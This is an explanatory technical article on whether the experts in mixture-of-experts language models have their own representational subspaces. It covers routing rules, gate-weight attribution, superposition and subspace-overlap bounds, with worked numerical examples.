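# Do the experts in a mixture-of-experts language model have representations of their own?

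## What is a mixture-of-experts layer, and how does a language model represent things in it?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model processes each token (a word or a fragment of one) with only a small part of its network. In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every token goes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. An MoE layer has many feed-forward networks side by side, called *experts*, and a small component called the *router* that selects a few of them for each token. This lets developers add parameters without adding much computation per token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS as examples.

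The word "expert" suggests a division of labour, but whether the experts also have separate internal representations is an open question. Each expert might use its own directions in the model's activation space, or all of them might share one set of directions and use it differently. Understanding this question requires knowing what an expert computes and what it means for a direction to represent something.

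### The residual stream and the feed-forward network

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Mixtral). Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector (its embedding) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer's output therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

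A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward network then works on each token alone. With h for the vector that enters the layer, and leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each part:

x = h + Attention(h)

h′ = x + FFN(x)

The feed-forward network is a pair of matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) gives the usual form:

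FFN(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁ belongs to one *neuron* and is the direction that neuron reads. The neuron's activation is the dot product of its row with x, plus a constant, passed through σ. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The matching column of W₂ is the direction the neuron writes, scaled by its activation. For example, with a ReLU, a neuron whose row is (1, −1, 0) and whose constant is zero has an activation of 2 on the vector (3, 1, 5), so it adds twice its column to the stream.

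Many recent models use a gated variant, which *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) writes as W_down(W_up x ⊙ Act(W_gate x)), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron in this variant has two reading directions but still one writing direction.

### From hidden state to layer output

An MoE layer keeps attention unchanged and replaces the single feed-forward network with several experts. For example, a layer might have four experts and use two per token. Such a layer processes a token as follows.

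1. The hidden state x arrives from the residual stream.
2. The router takes the dot product of x with a learned vector for each expert (some routers also add a constant). The results are the *router logits*. Say they are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0.
3. Top-k selection keeps the k highest. With k = 2, experts 1 and 2 form the token's *route*, and experts 3 and 4 do not run at all.
4. A softmax turns the logits of the selected experts into positive *gate weights* that sum to one. Here they are e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and e¹/(e² + e¹) = 0.27.
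5. The selected experts each compute an output from the same x. Calling these outputs u₁ and u₂, the layer's output is y = 0.73u₁ + 0.27u₂.
6. The model adds y to the residual stream, so that h′ = x + y.

In general, with S for the route:

y = Σ gⱼuⱼ, summed over the experts j in S

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes this recipe. Other models change the order of the steps. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies the softmax to all the logits first and then keeps the top values unchanged. In the example, the weights become 0.61 and 0.22. Their ratio is the same as before, but they no longer sum to one, and the logits of experts that did not run now affect the size of the layer's output. Anyone who compares gate weights between two models needs to know which order each uses.

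All experts in a layer read the same kind of vector and write into the same stream, so it is meaningful to compare their directions. The stream receives only the weighted sum of their outputs. To learn what expert 1 contributed, a researcher has to record u₁ before the addition, because it cannot be recovered from y alone.

The table gives the configurations of five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Mixtral figures are from Jiang and colleagues, and the rest are from Yoon and colleagues.

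| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Parameters, total / active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47B / 13B |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 | 30.5B / 3.3B |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | 0 | 21B / 3.6B |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 16B / 2.4B |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 7B / 1.3B |

A Mixtral layer can pick two experts from eight in 28 ways, while a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations. Dai and colleagues argue for using many small experts because they can be combined more flexibly and each can hold more focused knowledge. The drawback for an analyst is that a Qwen3 expert always acts together with seven others.

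*Shared experts* are feed-forward networks that run for every token, whatever the router's scores. Dai and colleagues reason that tokens of all sorts need some common knowledge, and that without a common place for it, several routed experts will each learn the same thing. A shared expert is meant to learn that knowledge and leave the routed experts free to specialise. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a design with no shared experts, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that commonly used abilities then form within the routed experts. Some overlap between experts in such a model would therefore be unsurprising.

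*Load balancing* deals with a different problem. Left to itself, training can settle on a few favoured experts while the others get too few tokens to learn from, a failure known as routing collapse. Dai and colleagues counter it with an extra term in the training loss:

L = α Σ fᵢPᵢ, summed over the routed experts i

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that select expert i, scaled so that even use gives 1; Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert; and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is 1 when use is even, and would be 16 if eight of 128 experts took every token and all the probability. Qwen3's developers used a version of the loss computed over a global batch to encourage specialisation. According to the survey *DeepSeek* (2025), later DeepSeek models also use a bias for each expert to balance the load, so the experts that run may not be the ones with the highest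 raw scores. This makes it harder to use router scores to tie an activation to an expert.

Balanced use is weak evidence of specialisation. Yoon and colleagues point out that balancing losses depend only on aggregate statistics, so they don't measure whether a particular token went to a suitable expert. Experts become different from one another through the language-modelling loss, which, for each token, adjusts only the experts that ran.

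### Where the idea of an expert comes from

The idea that experts divide up the input is much older than language models. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained several small networks together with a gating network that determined which of them should handle each case. They wanted to stop different subtasks from interfering with one another inside a single network. On a task with four vowels that form two easily confused pairs, some experts learned to separate one pair and some the other. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended up with a weight of practically zero, so they went unused. In *Hierarchies of adaptive experts* (1991), Jordan and Jacobs extended the scheme to split the input space into nested regions.

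Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, stacked two such layers and trained them on images of handwritten digits shifted around the frame. The gating in the lower layer sorted images by the digit's position, and the gating in the upper layer sorted them by which digit it was. They too had to cap the use of each expert early in training, because the experts that did best at first would otherwise have dominated the rest. Every expert in their model still contributed to every output, and they left selecting only the top few for future work.

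These findings are about which inputs go to which experts. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral spread tokens over its experts in nearly the same way for physics and mathematics papers from a preprint archive, biology abstracts and philosophy texts, though it consistently sent indentation in code to the same experts. Even a clear division of inputs would not show whether the experts have representations of their own. If one expert received mostly French tokens and another mostly German ones, both might still read the same "this is a verb" direction from the residual stream.

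### Features, directions and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". The term has no agreed definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weigh three candidates and settle, without much attachment, on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The working assumption in most of this research is that features are directions. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. On this view an activation is a weighted sum:

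h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

where each w is a feature's direction and each f says how strongly the feature is present.

A *subspace* is the set of all vectors that some group of directions can produce. In three dimensions, the vectors of the form (a, b, 0) make up a flat plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace. A *basis* is a smallest set of directions that produces the whole subspace. One basis for that plane is (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another is (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Two experts could therefore share a subspace but tend to use different directions inside it, which is one reason the claim that each expert has its own basis needs careful wording.

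Real models do use small subspaces. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, reports that earlier layers write features into low-dimensional subspaces that later layers read, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2. But an expert's outputs can also be confined to a subspace simply because it has few neurons. An expert with 500 neurons writes along 500 columns, so apart from a constant offset its outputs can fill at most 500 dimensions of the stream, even if its weights are random and untrained. Mixtral's experts are not limited in this way, because each has 14,336 neurons and the stream has only 4,096 dimensions.

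The coordinates of the residual stream are a poor guide to how the model represents things. If we rotate every vector in the stream, and rotate the matrices that read and write it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. Individual neurons in a feed-forward network are different, because σ acts on each one separately, which somewhat favors features that line up with neurons. In practice, the stream's coordinates are not quite arbitrary either. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) confirmed that some of them stand out and tentatively attributed this to Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights in training.

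A space with n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. Storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap a little, is called *superposition*. In one toy experiment from the 2022 paper, a small network had five features to store in two dimensions. When most features were present at once, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

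Superposition is useful only when features rarely occur together, as the pentagon shows. Suppose its features are labelled A to E in order. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if only A is present, with strength 1, a readout along B gives 0.31 instead of zero. This leakage is called *interference*. The toy model's readout, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes as f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every value and setting negatives to zero. Only A then remains, reduced to 0.69. But if A and C are both present, their vectors add up to one that points along B, so the same readout returns B, which is absent, and misses both A and C.

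High-dimensional spaces have far more room for superposition because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results from toy models carry over to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition, which requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated type recover each feature to a stated accuracy. The type of decoder matters because when two sparse features share one dimension, a ReLU decoder can recover both almost perfectly if they are rare enough, while a linear decoder misses at least half of each one's variance.

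Researchers don't know in advance which features a trained model represents, so they have to estimate them, usually with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). An SAE is a separate small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called *latents*. Trained on activations from the pentagon, an SAE with five latents would ideally find the five feature directions and use just one latent whenever one feature is present. In a language model, researchers can't check the SAE's answer this way because they don't know the true features.

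Shi and colleagues collect the ways this goes wrong. An SAE can split one feature of the network into several latents. High scores can also be misleading, because SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points came close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Splitting is a particular problem for work on experts. If the model has a single verb feature but the SAE has one latent for French verbs and another for German verbs, the French and German experts from the earlier example will appear to use different features when they actually use the same one.

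## What does it mean for an expert to have a sub-basis of its own?

A *sub-basis* is a small subset of the directions a layer uses that one expert has for itself. To test whether experts have sub-bases, a researcher must decide where in the computation to look for these directions and how strictly to interpret "for itself". Studies that choose differently can reach opposite answers about the same model.

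### Four places where experts could differ

The claim that an expert has a sub-basis of its own could be true of the hidden states it receives, its internal neurons, the vectors it writes, or the way later layers read those vectors.

An expert's *routed set* is all the tokens in a corpus that the router sends to it. To look for a subspace, researchers collect the hidden states the expert receives for these tokens and find the directions along which they vary most, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). Earlier layers, not the expert, produce these hidden states, and the router determines which ones reach the expert. The French and German experts from the earlier example could therefore have different input subspaces even if both computed exactly the same function.

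By construction, each expert has its own internal neurons. A layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts with 768 neurons each, or 98,304 neurons in total. In a vector of all their activations, each expert has its own block of 768 coordinates, and the blocks are orthogonal. The same would be true of a layer with random weights, or of a layer made by copying one expert 128 times, so separate neurons are not evidence of separate representations. It remains an open question whether the internal neurons of different experts respond to different things.

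Comparing the experts' weights does not settle that question either, because experts with almost orthogonal weights can still produce similar outputs. In *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, Kim (2026) trained a small language model with about 130 million parameters and eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. Kim flattened one weight matrix from each expert into a vector and compared the vectors. The average squared cosine between two experts' vectors was about 0.0005, so their weights were almost orthogonal. But when two experts processed the same token, their outputs had an average squared cosine of 0.57, which corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees.

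Low overlap between such lists is the default. Each list had about a million entries, and two random lists of that length have a squared cosine of around one millionth. Reordering an expert's neurons also changes its list without changing what it computes, so two experts with identical functions could look orthogonal. Kim adds a mathematical reason: flattened matrices are orthogonal whenever the products of their matching entries add up to zero, which is a weak condition. For example, take

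W₁ = [1 0; 0 1] and W₂ = [1 0; 0 −1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Flattened, these are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, −1), whose dot product is zero. Yet both matrices turn the input (1, 0) into (1, 0).

Kim also added a penalty for overlapping weights to the training loss to push the experts apart. The weight overlap rose instead, and the output overlap stayed near 0.57 whatever the strength of the penalty. The model is far smaller than those in common use, and Kim's measure does not subtract the average output, so a component common to all outputs would raise the score. Even so, the experiment clearly shows that experts' outputs can overlap even when their weights look separate.

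Experts can read the same direction, such as the one for "this is a verb", and still write different vectors. *SD-MoE* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reading and writing separately. It uses singular value decomposition, which finds the input directions a matrix amplifies most and the output directions they lead to. It compares input directions for the matrices that read from the residual stream, and output directions for the matrix that writes to it.

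Later layers are the hardest place to study because they read the residual stream through dot products, so they can be unaffected by a difference that looks large and affected by one that looks small. Suppose one expert writes (1, 1, 0) and another writes (1, −1, 0). These vectors are orthogonal, but a later neuron that reads along (1, 0, 0) gets 1 from both. If the experts instead write (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), the angle between the vectors is only about 11 degrees, but a later neuron that reads along (0, 1, 0) gets 1 from one expert and −1 from the other.

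Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, come closest to testing whether an expert has a sub-basis of its own. They found that experts in six models receive hidden states from heavily overlapping subspaces. In three of the models, they then kept each token's route fixed, added its experts one at a time in order of router score, and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Adding the next expert improved the prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. Experts with similar inputs can therefore make different contributions, though the test does not identify which directions the later layers used.

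Another study separates inputs from functions and relies on *principal angles*, which describe how closely two subspaces coincide. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one possible using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. A floor and a wall have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees, because they share the line where they meet and are otherwise perpendicular.

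Liu (2026), in *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, compared the five main directions of each expert's routed set in Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen1.5-MoE. The distances between experts correspond to typical principal angles of 53 to 69 degrees, depending on the model and layer, so the input subspaces were distinct but not orthogonal. Liu also compared the experts' *Jacobians*, which describe how a small change in an expert's input changes its output. Their average cosine was between 0.03 and 0.09 in Mixtral and practically zero in Qwen. Liu concludes that experts differ more in what they compute than in where their inputs lie. This is plausible, but Liu flattens the Jacobians before comparing them, and the two small matrices above have a cosine of zero when flattened yet still treat some inputs identically.

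### Three strengths of the claim

In the strictest version, experts have *disjoint subspaces*, meaning that every principal angle between two experts' subspaces is 90 degrees and the mean squared cosine is zero. Removing one expert's subspace from another expert's vectors would then change nothing, and a feature's direction would identify the expert it belongs to. "Disjoint" sometimes has a looser meaning, that two subspaces share only the zero vector. This is a weak condition, since even two lines one degree apart satisfy it.

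A more moderate version is that experts have *distinct but overlapping subspaces*. If so, an expert's own subspace should account for its vectors better than another expert's subspace of the same rank (number of dimensions) does, but the other expert's subspace should still account for a good part of them.

Tian and colleagues tested two extreme possibilities for the hidden states that experts receive. If experts strictly divided the directions among themselves, the distance between two experts' subspaces would be well above the variation within a single expert's routed set. If experts were interchangeable, the subspaces of a token's selected experts would fit its hidden state no better than those of a comparable set of other experts. In three layers of each of the six models, the distances between experts were about the same as the variation within them, which counts against a strict division.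 The selected experts' subspaces also fitted the token's hidden state better than the alternatives in all 18 cases, though in one case by only about 1%. Both results favor overlapping subspaces.

In the weakest version, all experts use one shared dictionary of features, but to different degrees. A single sparse autoencoder should then be able to describe the vectors of every expert, and some of its latents should depend mostly on a few experts. The experts' subspaces could overlap to any degree, even completely.

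Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, describe a case like this. For each of three layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, they trained one SAE on the experts' combined output and calculated how much each expert contributed to each latent. They call an expert dominant for a latent if its share of the contributions, averaged over a corpus, is at least 20%. In a typical pair of experts, both were dominant for only about 0.01% of the latents for which at least one was dominant.

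That is almost complete separation of features, but it doesn't imply separate subspaces. Each SAE has 1,048,576 latents, or 8,192 for each of the 128 experts if divided equally. The stream has only 2,048 dimensions, so a single expert's latents could span all of it. The method also starts from one dictionary for all experts, so it can show that they use the dictionary differently but can't test whether a separate dictionary would describe each expert better. Under what *RouterInterp* (2026) calls the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, an expert serves many unrelated small domains, so its share of the dictionary need not have a common theme.

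Experts that share a dictionary can appear to use disjoint subspaces if a researcher keeps too few directions for each expert. Suppose two experts both use the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), always one at a time and at the same strength. Expert A uses the first feature on 90% of its tokens and the second on 10%, while expert B does the reverse. If the researcher keeps only the strongest direction for each expert, the angle between them is 90 degrees. If the researcher keeps two directions for each, both experts span the same plane. Liu kept five directions and Tian and colleagues kept 128, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

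### How many separate subspaces fit in the stream?

In the strictest sense, the size of an expert's sub-basis is limited by its number of neurons. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that the residual stream of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 2,048 dimensions and each expert has 768 neurons. An expert's outputs therefore span at most 768 of the 2,048 dimensions.

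At full rank, each expert's output subspace has 768 dimensions. Two experts can fit in the stream without overlap, since together they take up 1,536 of its 2,048 dimensions, but a third would bring the total to 2,304. So at most two of the 128 experts can have orthogonal output subspaces. The limit is the same if the subspaces only have to be independent, meaning that no expert's vectors can be built from those of the others. Any two experts could still have no direction in common, but then at least 256 dimensions of a third expert's subspace would lie within the space that the first two span together. For all 128 experts to have orthogonal subspaces of equal size, each could have at most 16 dimensions.

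Experts have even less room to read from separate subspaces than to write to them. Each neuron has two reading directions, so an expert can read up to 1,536 dimensions, and two experts that each read that many must share at least 1,024 of them. In GPT-OSS-20B, each expert has 2,880 neurons and the stream has 2,880 dimensions, so a single expert can write to the whole stream.

These counts show that experts must overlap, but not by how much. Suppose N experts each have a subspace of rank p in a stream with d dimensions, and let Pᵢ be the matrix that projects a vector onto expert i's subspace. The trace of Pᵢ (the sum of its diagonal entries) is p, and the trace of PᵢPⱼ is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces of experts i and j. The minimum overlap then follows in four steps.

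1. Add up all the projections to get S = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N. The trace of S is Np, which is also the sum of its d eigenvalues.
2. The trace of S² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For a fixed total, this is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, at Np/d each. So the trace of S² is at least d(Np/d)², or (Np)²/d.
3. Multiply out S². Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so the terms PᵢPᵢ contribute Np in total. The other N(N − 1) terms contribute N(N − 1)pc, where c is the mean squared cosine over all pairs of experts.
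4. Therefore Np + N(N − 1)pc ≥ (Np)²/d. Dividing by Np and rearranging gives

c ≥ (Np/d − 1)/(N − 1)

Three evenly spaced lines in a plane give an easy check of the formula. The lines are 60 degrees apart, and with N = 3, p = 1 and d = 2 the formula gives 0.25, the squared cosine of 60 degrees. A closely related result limits how far apart the closest two of N subspaces can be. *Constructing packings in Grassmannian manifolds via alternating projection* (2007) calls it the Rankin bound and derives it by treating each subspace as a point on a sphere.

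The table applies the formula to a stream with 2,048 dimensions. The first row uses a size typical of studies of routed hidden states, and the other rows use the dimensions of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Subspaces | Number (N) | Rank (p) | Lowest possible mean squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main input directions of 64 experts | 64 | 128 | 0.048 |
| Full output spaces of all experts | 128 | 768 | 0.370 |
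| Full output spaces of one token's experts | 8 | 768 | 0.286 |
| Full reading spaces of all experts | 128 | 1,536 | 0.748 |
| Small output spaces of all experts | 128 | 16 | 0 |

Tian and colleagues compared the input subspaces of 82 experts in layer 24 of the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. At rank 128, the formula gives a minimum overlap of 0.051 for this many experts, and random subspaces would average 0.0625. The average distance reported in the paper corresponds to a mean squared cosine of about 0.28, more than five times the minimum. The subspaces could have overlapped much less, so the extra overlap must have some other cause. A common set of 512 directions, a quarter of the stream, accounted for about 82% of a typical expert's input subspace in this model.

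Measurements by Huang and colleagues count against disjoint subspaces, even if full rank is the wrong standard for judging them. An expert may rely on a few strong directions and barely use the rest, and 16 dimensions for each of 128 experts would fit. But in a DeepSeek model, the strongest 1% of singular directions accounted for over 30% of the total squared strength of the experts' weights, and the experts were most alike in these directions. Their similarity was about 0.8 there, compared with about 0.1 in the rest.

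The similarity score is the cosine of only the smallest principal angle, which makes it lenient. A floor and a wall, which meet in a line, would score 1. A score of 0.8 means that the closest directions in two experts' leading subspaces are about 37 degrees apart. The subspaces are therefore not orthogonal, though that doesn't make them the same.

The experts' subspaces therefore cannot all be strictly disjoint at full rank. Their strongest directions could still be disjoint, but those are the ones experts share most. Experts can still have distinct subspaces that overlap. Superposition also allows them to have features of their own. Each expert could use thousands of directions that other experts rarely use, even if every expert's directions span the same subspace.

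## How do router logits tie an activation to an expert?

A researcher comparing the experts' directions first has to decide which activations belong to which expert. The router logits are the obvious starting point, since the model computes one for every expert at every token. They show which experts received a token, but not how much each one added to the residual stream.

### Recording the route

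The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on a corpus. At the chosen layer, save the hidden state x that enters the router and the router logits. For a question about what experts write, also save each selected expert's output uⱼ.
2. Apply the model's own selection rule to recover each token's route.
3. Apply the model's own weighting rule to obtain the gate weights.
4. Assign each token to one or more experts.

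In a layer with four experts and top-2 selection, a token might have logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. Mixtral's rule applies a softmax only to the selected experts' logits, so experts 1 and 2 run with gate weights of 0.731 and 0.269.

Software does not always save what its labels suggest, so even the first step can go wrong. The Transformers library, which many researchers use to run open-weight models, can return router logits on request. Hugging Face's documentation page *Mixtral* describes the returned values as both raw logits and "post-softmax". The two are easy to tell apart, since probabilities are never negative and sum to one across the experts. In the example, the probabilities would be 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. A researcher who mistook these for logits and applied a second softmax to the top two would get incorrect gate weights of 0.60 and 0.40. The error would be easy to miss because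 softmax preserves order, so the selected experts would still be correct.

Saving the route and the activations in the same run is also safer. NVIDIA's *Design Document* for a feature that replays saved routes says that small differences in floating-point precision can change routing decisions between runs. NVIDIA's *Router Replay* guide adds that two valid implementations of a router can choose different experts for the same token. vLLM's *routed experts replay* page shows that an engine for running models can copy the selected experts' ID numbers immediately after selection, which avoids recomputing them from the logits.

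Only tokens near the selection boundary are at risk. *RouterInterp* defines an expert's *routing margin* as its logit minus the k-th highest logit among the other experts, so the margin is positive when the router selects the expert. In the example, expert 2 has a margin of 1 and expert 3 has a margin of −1. A researcher can leave out tokens with margins near zero and check whether the results change.

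### Hard, counted and gate-weighted assignment

*Hard assignment* labels each token with only its top expert. *Counted assignment* puts the token in the routed set of every selected expert. *Gate-weighted assignment* also does this, but counts the token in proportion to each expert's gate weight.

Suppose a corpus has just three tokens, with logits (2, 1, 0, −1), (0, 1, 2, −1) and (−1, 1, 0, 2). Expert 2 comes second every time, behind a different expert. The sizes of the routed sets are then:

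| Expert | Hard | Counted | Gate-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

Expert 2 has no routed set under hard assignment, even though it processed every token. The problem grows with the number of experts selected per token. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, where eight experts process each token, Zhuo and colleagues found that the largest gate weight averages 0.231. Hard assignment in that layer therefore ignores about 77% of the gate weight. One advantage of hard assignment is that no token belongs to two sets, so any overlap between two experts' subspaces can't result from estimating them from the same vectors.

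Counted assignment has this weakness because two experts that the router always selected together would have identical routed sets, and so identical estimated input subspaces, whatever they computed. Dropping the shared tokens to avoid this removes the inputs that both experts process, and can make their subspaces look further apart than they are. The routed sets are also large. If the router used all experts equally, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive one token in 16, and an expert in Mixtral one in four.

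Counting works well for questions about how often an expert runs. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how often each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processed tokens from each of ten languages. They added up each expert's selection frequencies across the languages and called the expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than a set share of the total. This classification doesn't depend on the size of the expert's gate weights.

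Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used gate weights instead. They asked the open-weight models Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air the same factual questions in up to 42 languages, and looked for experts with higher gate weights in the languages where the model answered correctly. To get the gate weights, they converted the logits for each layer and token with the model's own weighting rule, set the weight to zero for every expert that did not run, and averaged over all prompt and answer tokens.

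Averaging reduces noise but also dilutes brief activity. An expert with a gate weight of 0.5 on one token out of 50, and zero on the rest, averages 0.01. In GLM-4.5-Air, Bandarkar and colleagues counted a difference between correct and incorrect languages only if it exceeded 0.01, so they could miss an expert that was active on only one token.

To estimate a subspace with gate weights, a researcher can run PCA on a weighted covariance matrix:

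Cⱼ = Σ gⱼ(t) (xₜ − mⱼ)(xₜ − mⱼ)ᵀ / Σ gⱼ(t)

Here t runs over the tokens, gⱼ(t) is expert j's gate weight on token t, and mⱼ is the weighted average of the hidden states. The weighting reduces the influence of tokens where the expert's gate weight is small, but there is still a sharp cutoff at selection. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the eighth-largest gate weight averages 0.074, while the ninth-ranked expert gets zero even if its logit is almost the same.

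Some researchers use the raw logit as the weight. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) treats it as a measure of how well a token matches an expert, because a routing probability also depends on the competing experts. In the running example, if expert 2's logit rose from 1 to 2, expert 1's gate weight would fall from 0.731 to 0.5 even though its own logit stayed the same. However, a raw logit doesn't give an expert's share of the output, since adding 10 to all four logits would leave every gate weight unchanged.

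### Splitting a readout over the experts

To measure what an expert contributes, the researcher has to specify what the contribution is to. A *linear readout* is the dot product of an activation with some fixed vector w. For example, w might be the direction a later neuron reads, or the direction a researcher has found to separate French text from German. For the layer's output y = Σ gⱼuⱼ, the readout splits exactly:

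w·y = w·(g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + …) = g₁(w·u₁) + g₂(w·u₂) + …

or, in short,

w·y = Σ gⱼ(w·uⱼ), summed over the experts in the route

This split is exact because the dot product of w with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Zhuo and colleagues apply the same split to the latents of a sparse autoencoder, where there is also a constant that belongs to no expert.

Suppose w·u₁ = 0.5 and w·u₂ = 3.0 in the running example. Expert 1 contributes 0.731 × 0.5 = 0.37 and expert 2 contributes 0.269 × 3.0 = 0.81. The readout is 1.17, and expert 2 supplies about 69% of it with 27% of the gate weight. In general, the ratio of two gate weights under this rule is e raised to the difference between their logits. An expert whose logit is lower by 1 therefore contributes more than the other expert whenever its readout, w·u, is more than 2.72 times as large.

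The split also depends on the readout w, so an expert has no single share of the work on a token. With another readout, for which the two experts give 2.0 and 0.1, expert 1 supplies 98%. Across the active latents in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest expert contribution averaged 51% of the total, more than twice the largest gate weight.

A router logit scores an expert for selection, and a higher logit does not necessarily come with stronger activity inside the expert. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU* compared each expert's router vector with the rows of its W_gate, which are one set of its neurons' reading directions, in seven separately trained small models. In the fourth layer, the average cosine became positive within a few hundred training steps but later turned negative in every model. After that change, moving a hidden state along an expert's router vector in that layer raises the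 expert's logit but tends to lower the input to its neurons' gates.

The split can continue inside an expert, down to its individual neurons, but comparing two prompts is harder. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of how small models represent whether a statement is true, confirmed in two Granite models that an MoE layer's total output adds to the residual stream just as a dense layer's does. But the two statements in a pair may go to different experts, which leaves no common set of neurons whose activations a researcher could subtract.

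Nonlinear readouts don't split into a separate contribution from each expert. Suppose a later neuron subtracts 1 from the readout and passes the result through a ReLU. Its activation is 0.17 with both experts' contributions and zero with either one alone, so any division of the 0.17 between them is a convention.

### The same logits under other routing rules

Gate weights depend on the router logits and on the rule the model uses to convert them into weights. The table applies four such rules to logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

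| Rule | Experts that run | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over the selected experts | 1 and 2 | 0.731, 0.269 |
| Softmax over all experts, then selection | 1 and 2 | 0.644, 0.237 |
| Sigmoid, scaled to sum to one over the selected experts | 1 and 2 | 0.546, 0.454 |
| The same sigmoid rule, with a balancing bias of 0.3 for expert 3 | 1 and 3 | 0.638, 0.362 |

The first two rules give each expert the same share of any readout, but the layer's whole output is about 12% smaller under the second. If a model, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, applies the softmax to all experts and then rescales the selected weights to sum to one, the common denominator cancels and the weights are the same as in the first row.

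A sigmoid turns each logit into a number between 0 and 1, independently of the other experts. When the logits are high, it compresses the differences between them. In the third row, expert 2's share of the readout from the earlier example rises from 69% to 83%, although the logits and the experts' outputs are unchanged.

The fourth row shows a more serious source of error. In the router that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, the balancing bias changes an expert's sigmoid score for selection only, and the gate weights come from the original scores. Here the bias raises expert 3's score from 0.5 to 0.8, above expert 2's 0.731. A researcher who took the two highest logits would assign the token to expert 2, which never ran. One who computed gate weights from the biased scores would also get the wrong values, 0.524 and 0.476.

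A model's code is the safest guide to its router, because published descriptions can also be misleading. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) explains DeepSeek-V3's bias correctly but presents it with a softmax over all the experts, whereas DeepSeek's own report specifies a sigmoid.

With softmax scores, the effect of a given bias also varies from token to token. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) points out that the gap between two experts' scores depends on all the other experts. In the running example, the gap between experts 2 and 3 is 0.15, so a bias of 0.1 for expert 3 doesn't change the route. If expert 1's logit were 5 instead of 2, the gap would shrink to 0.01 and the same bias would put expert 3 in the route.

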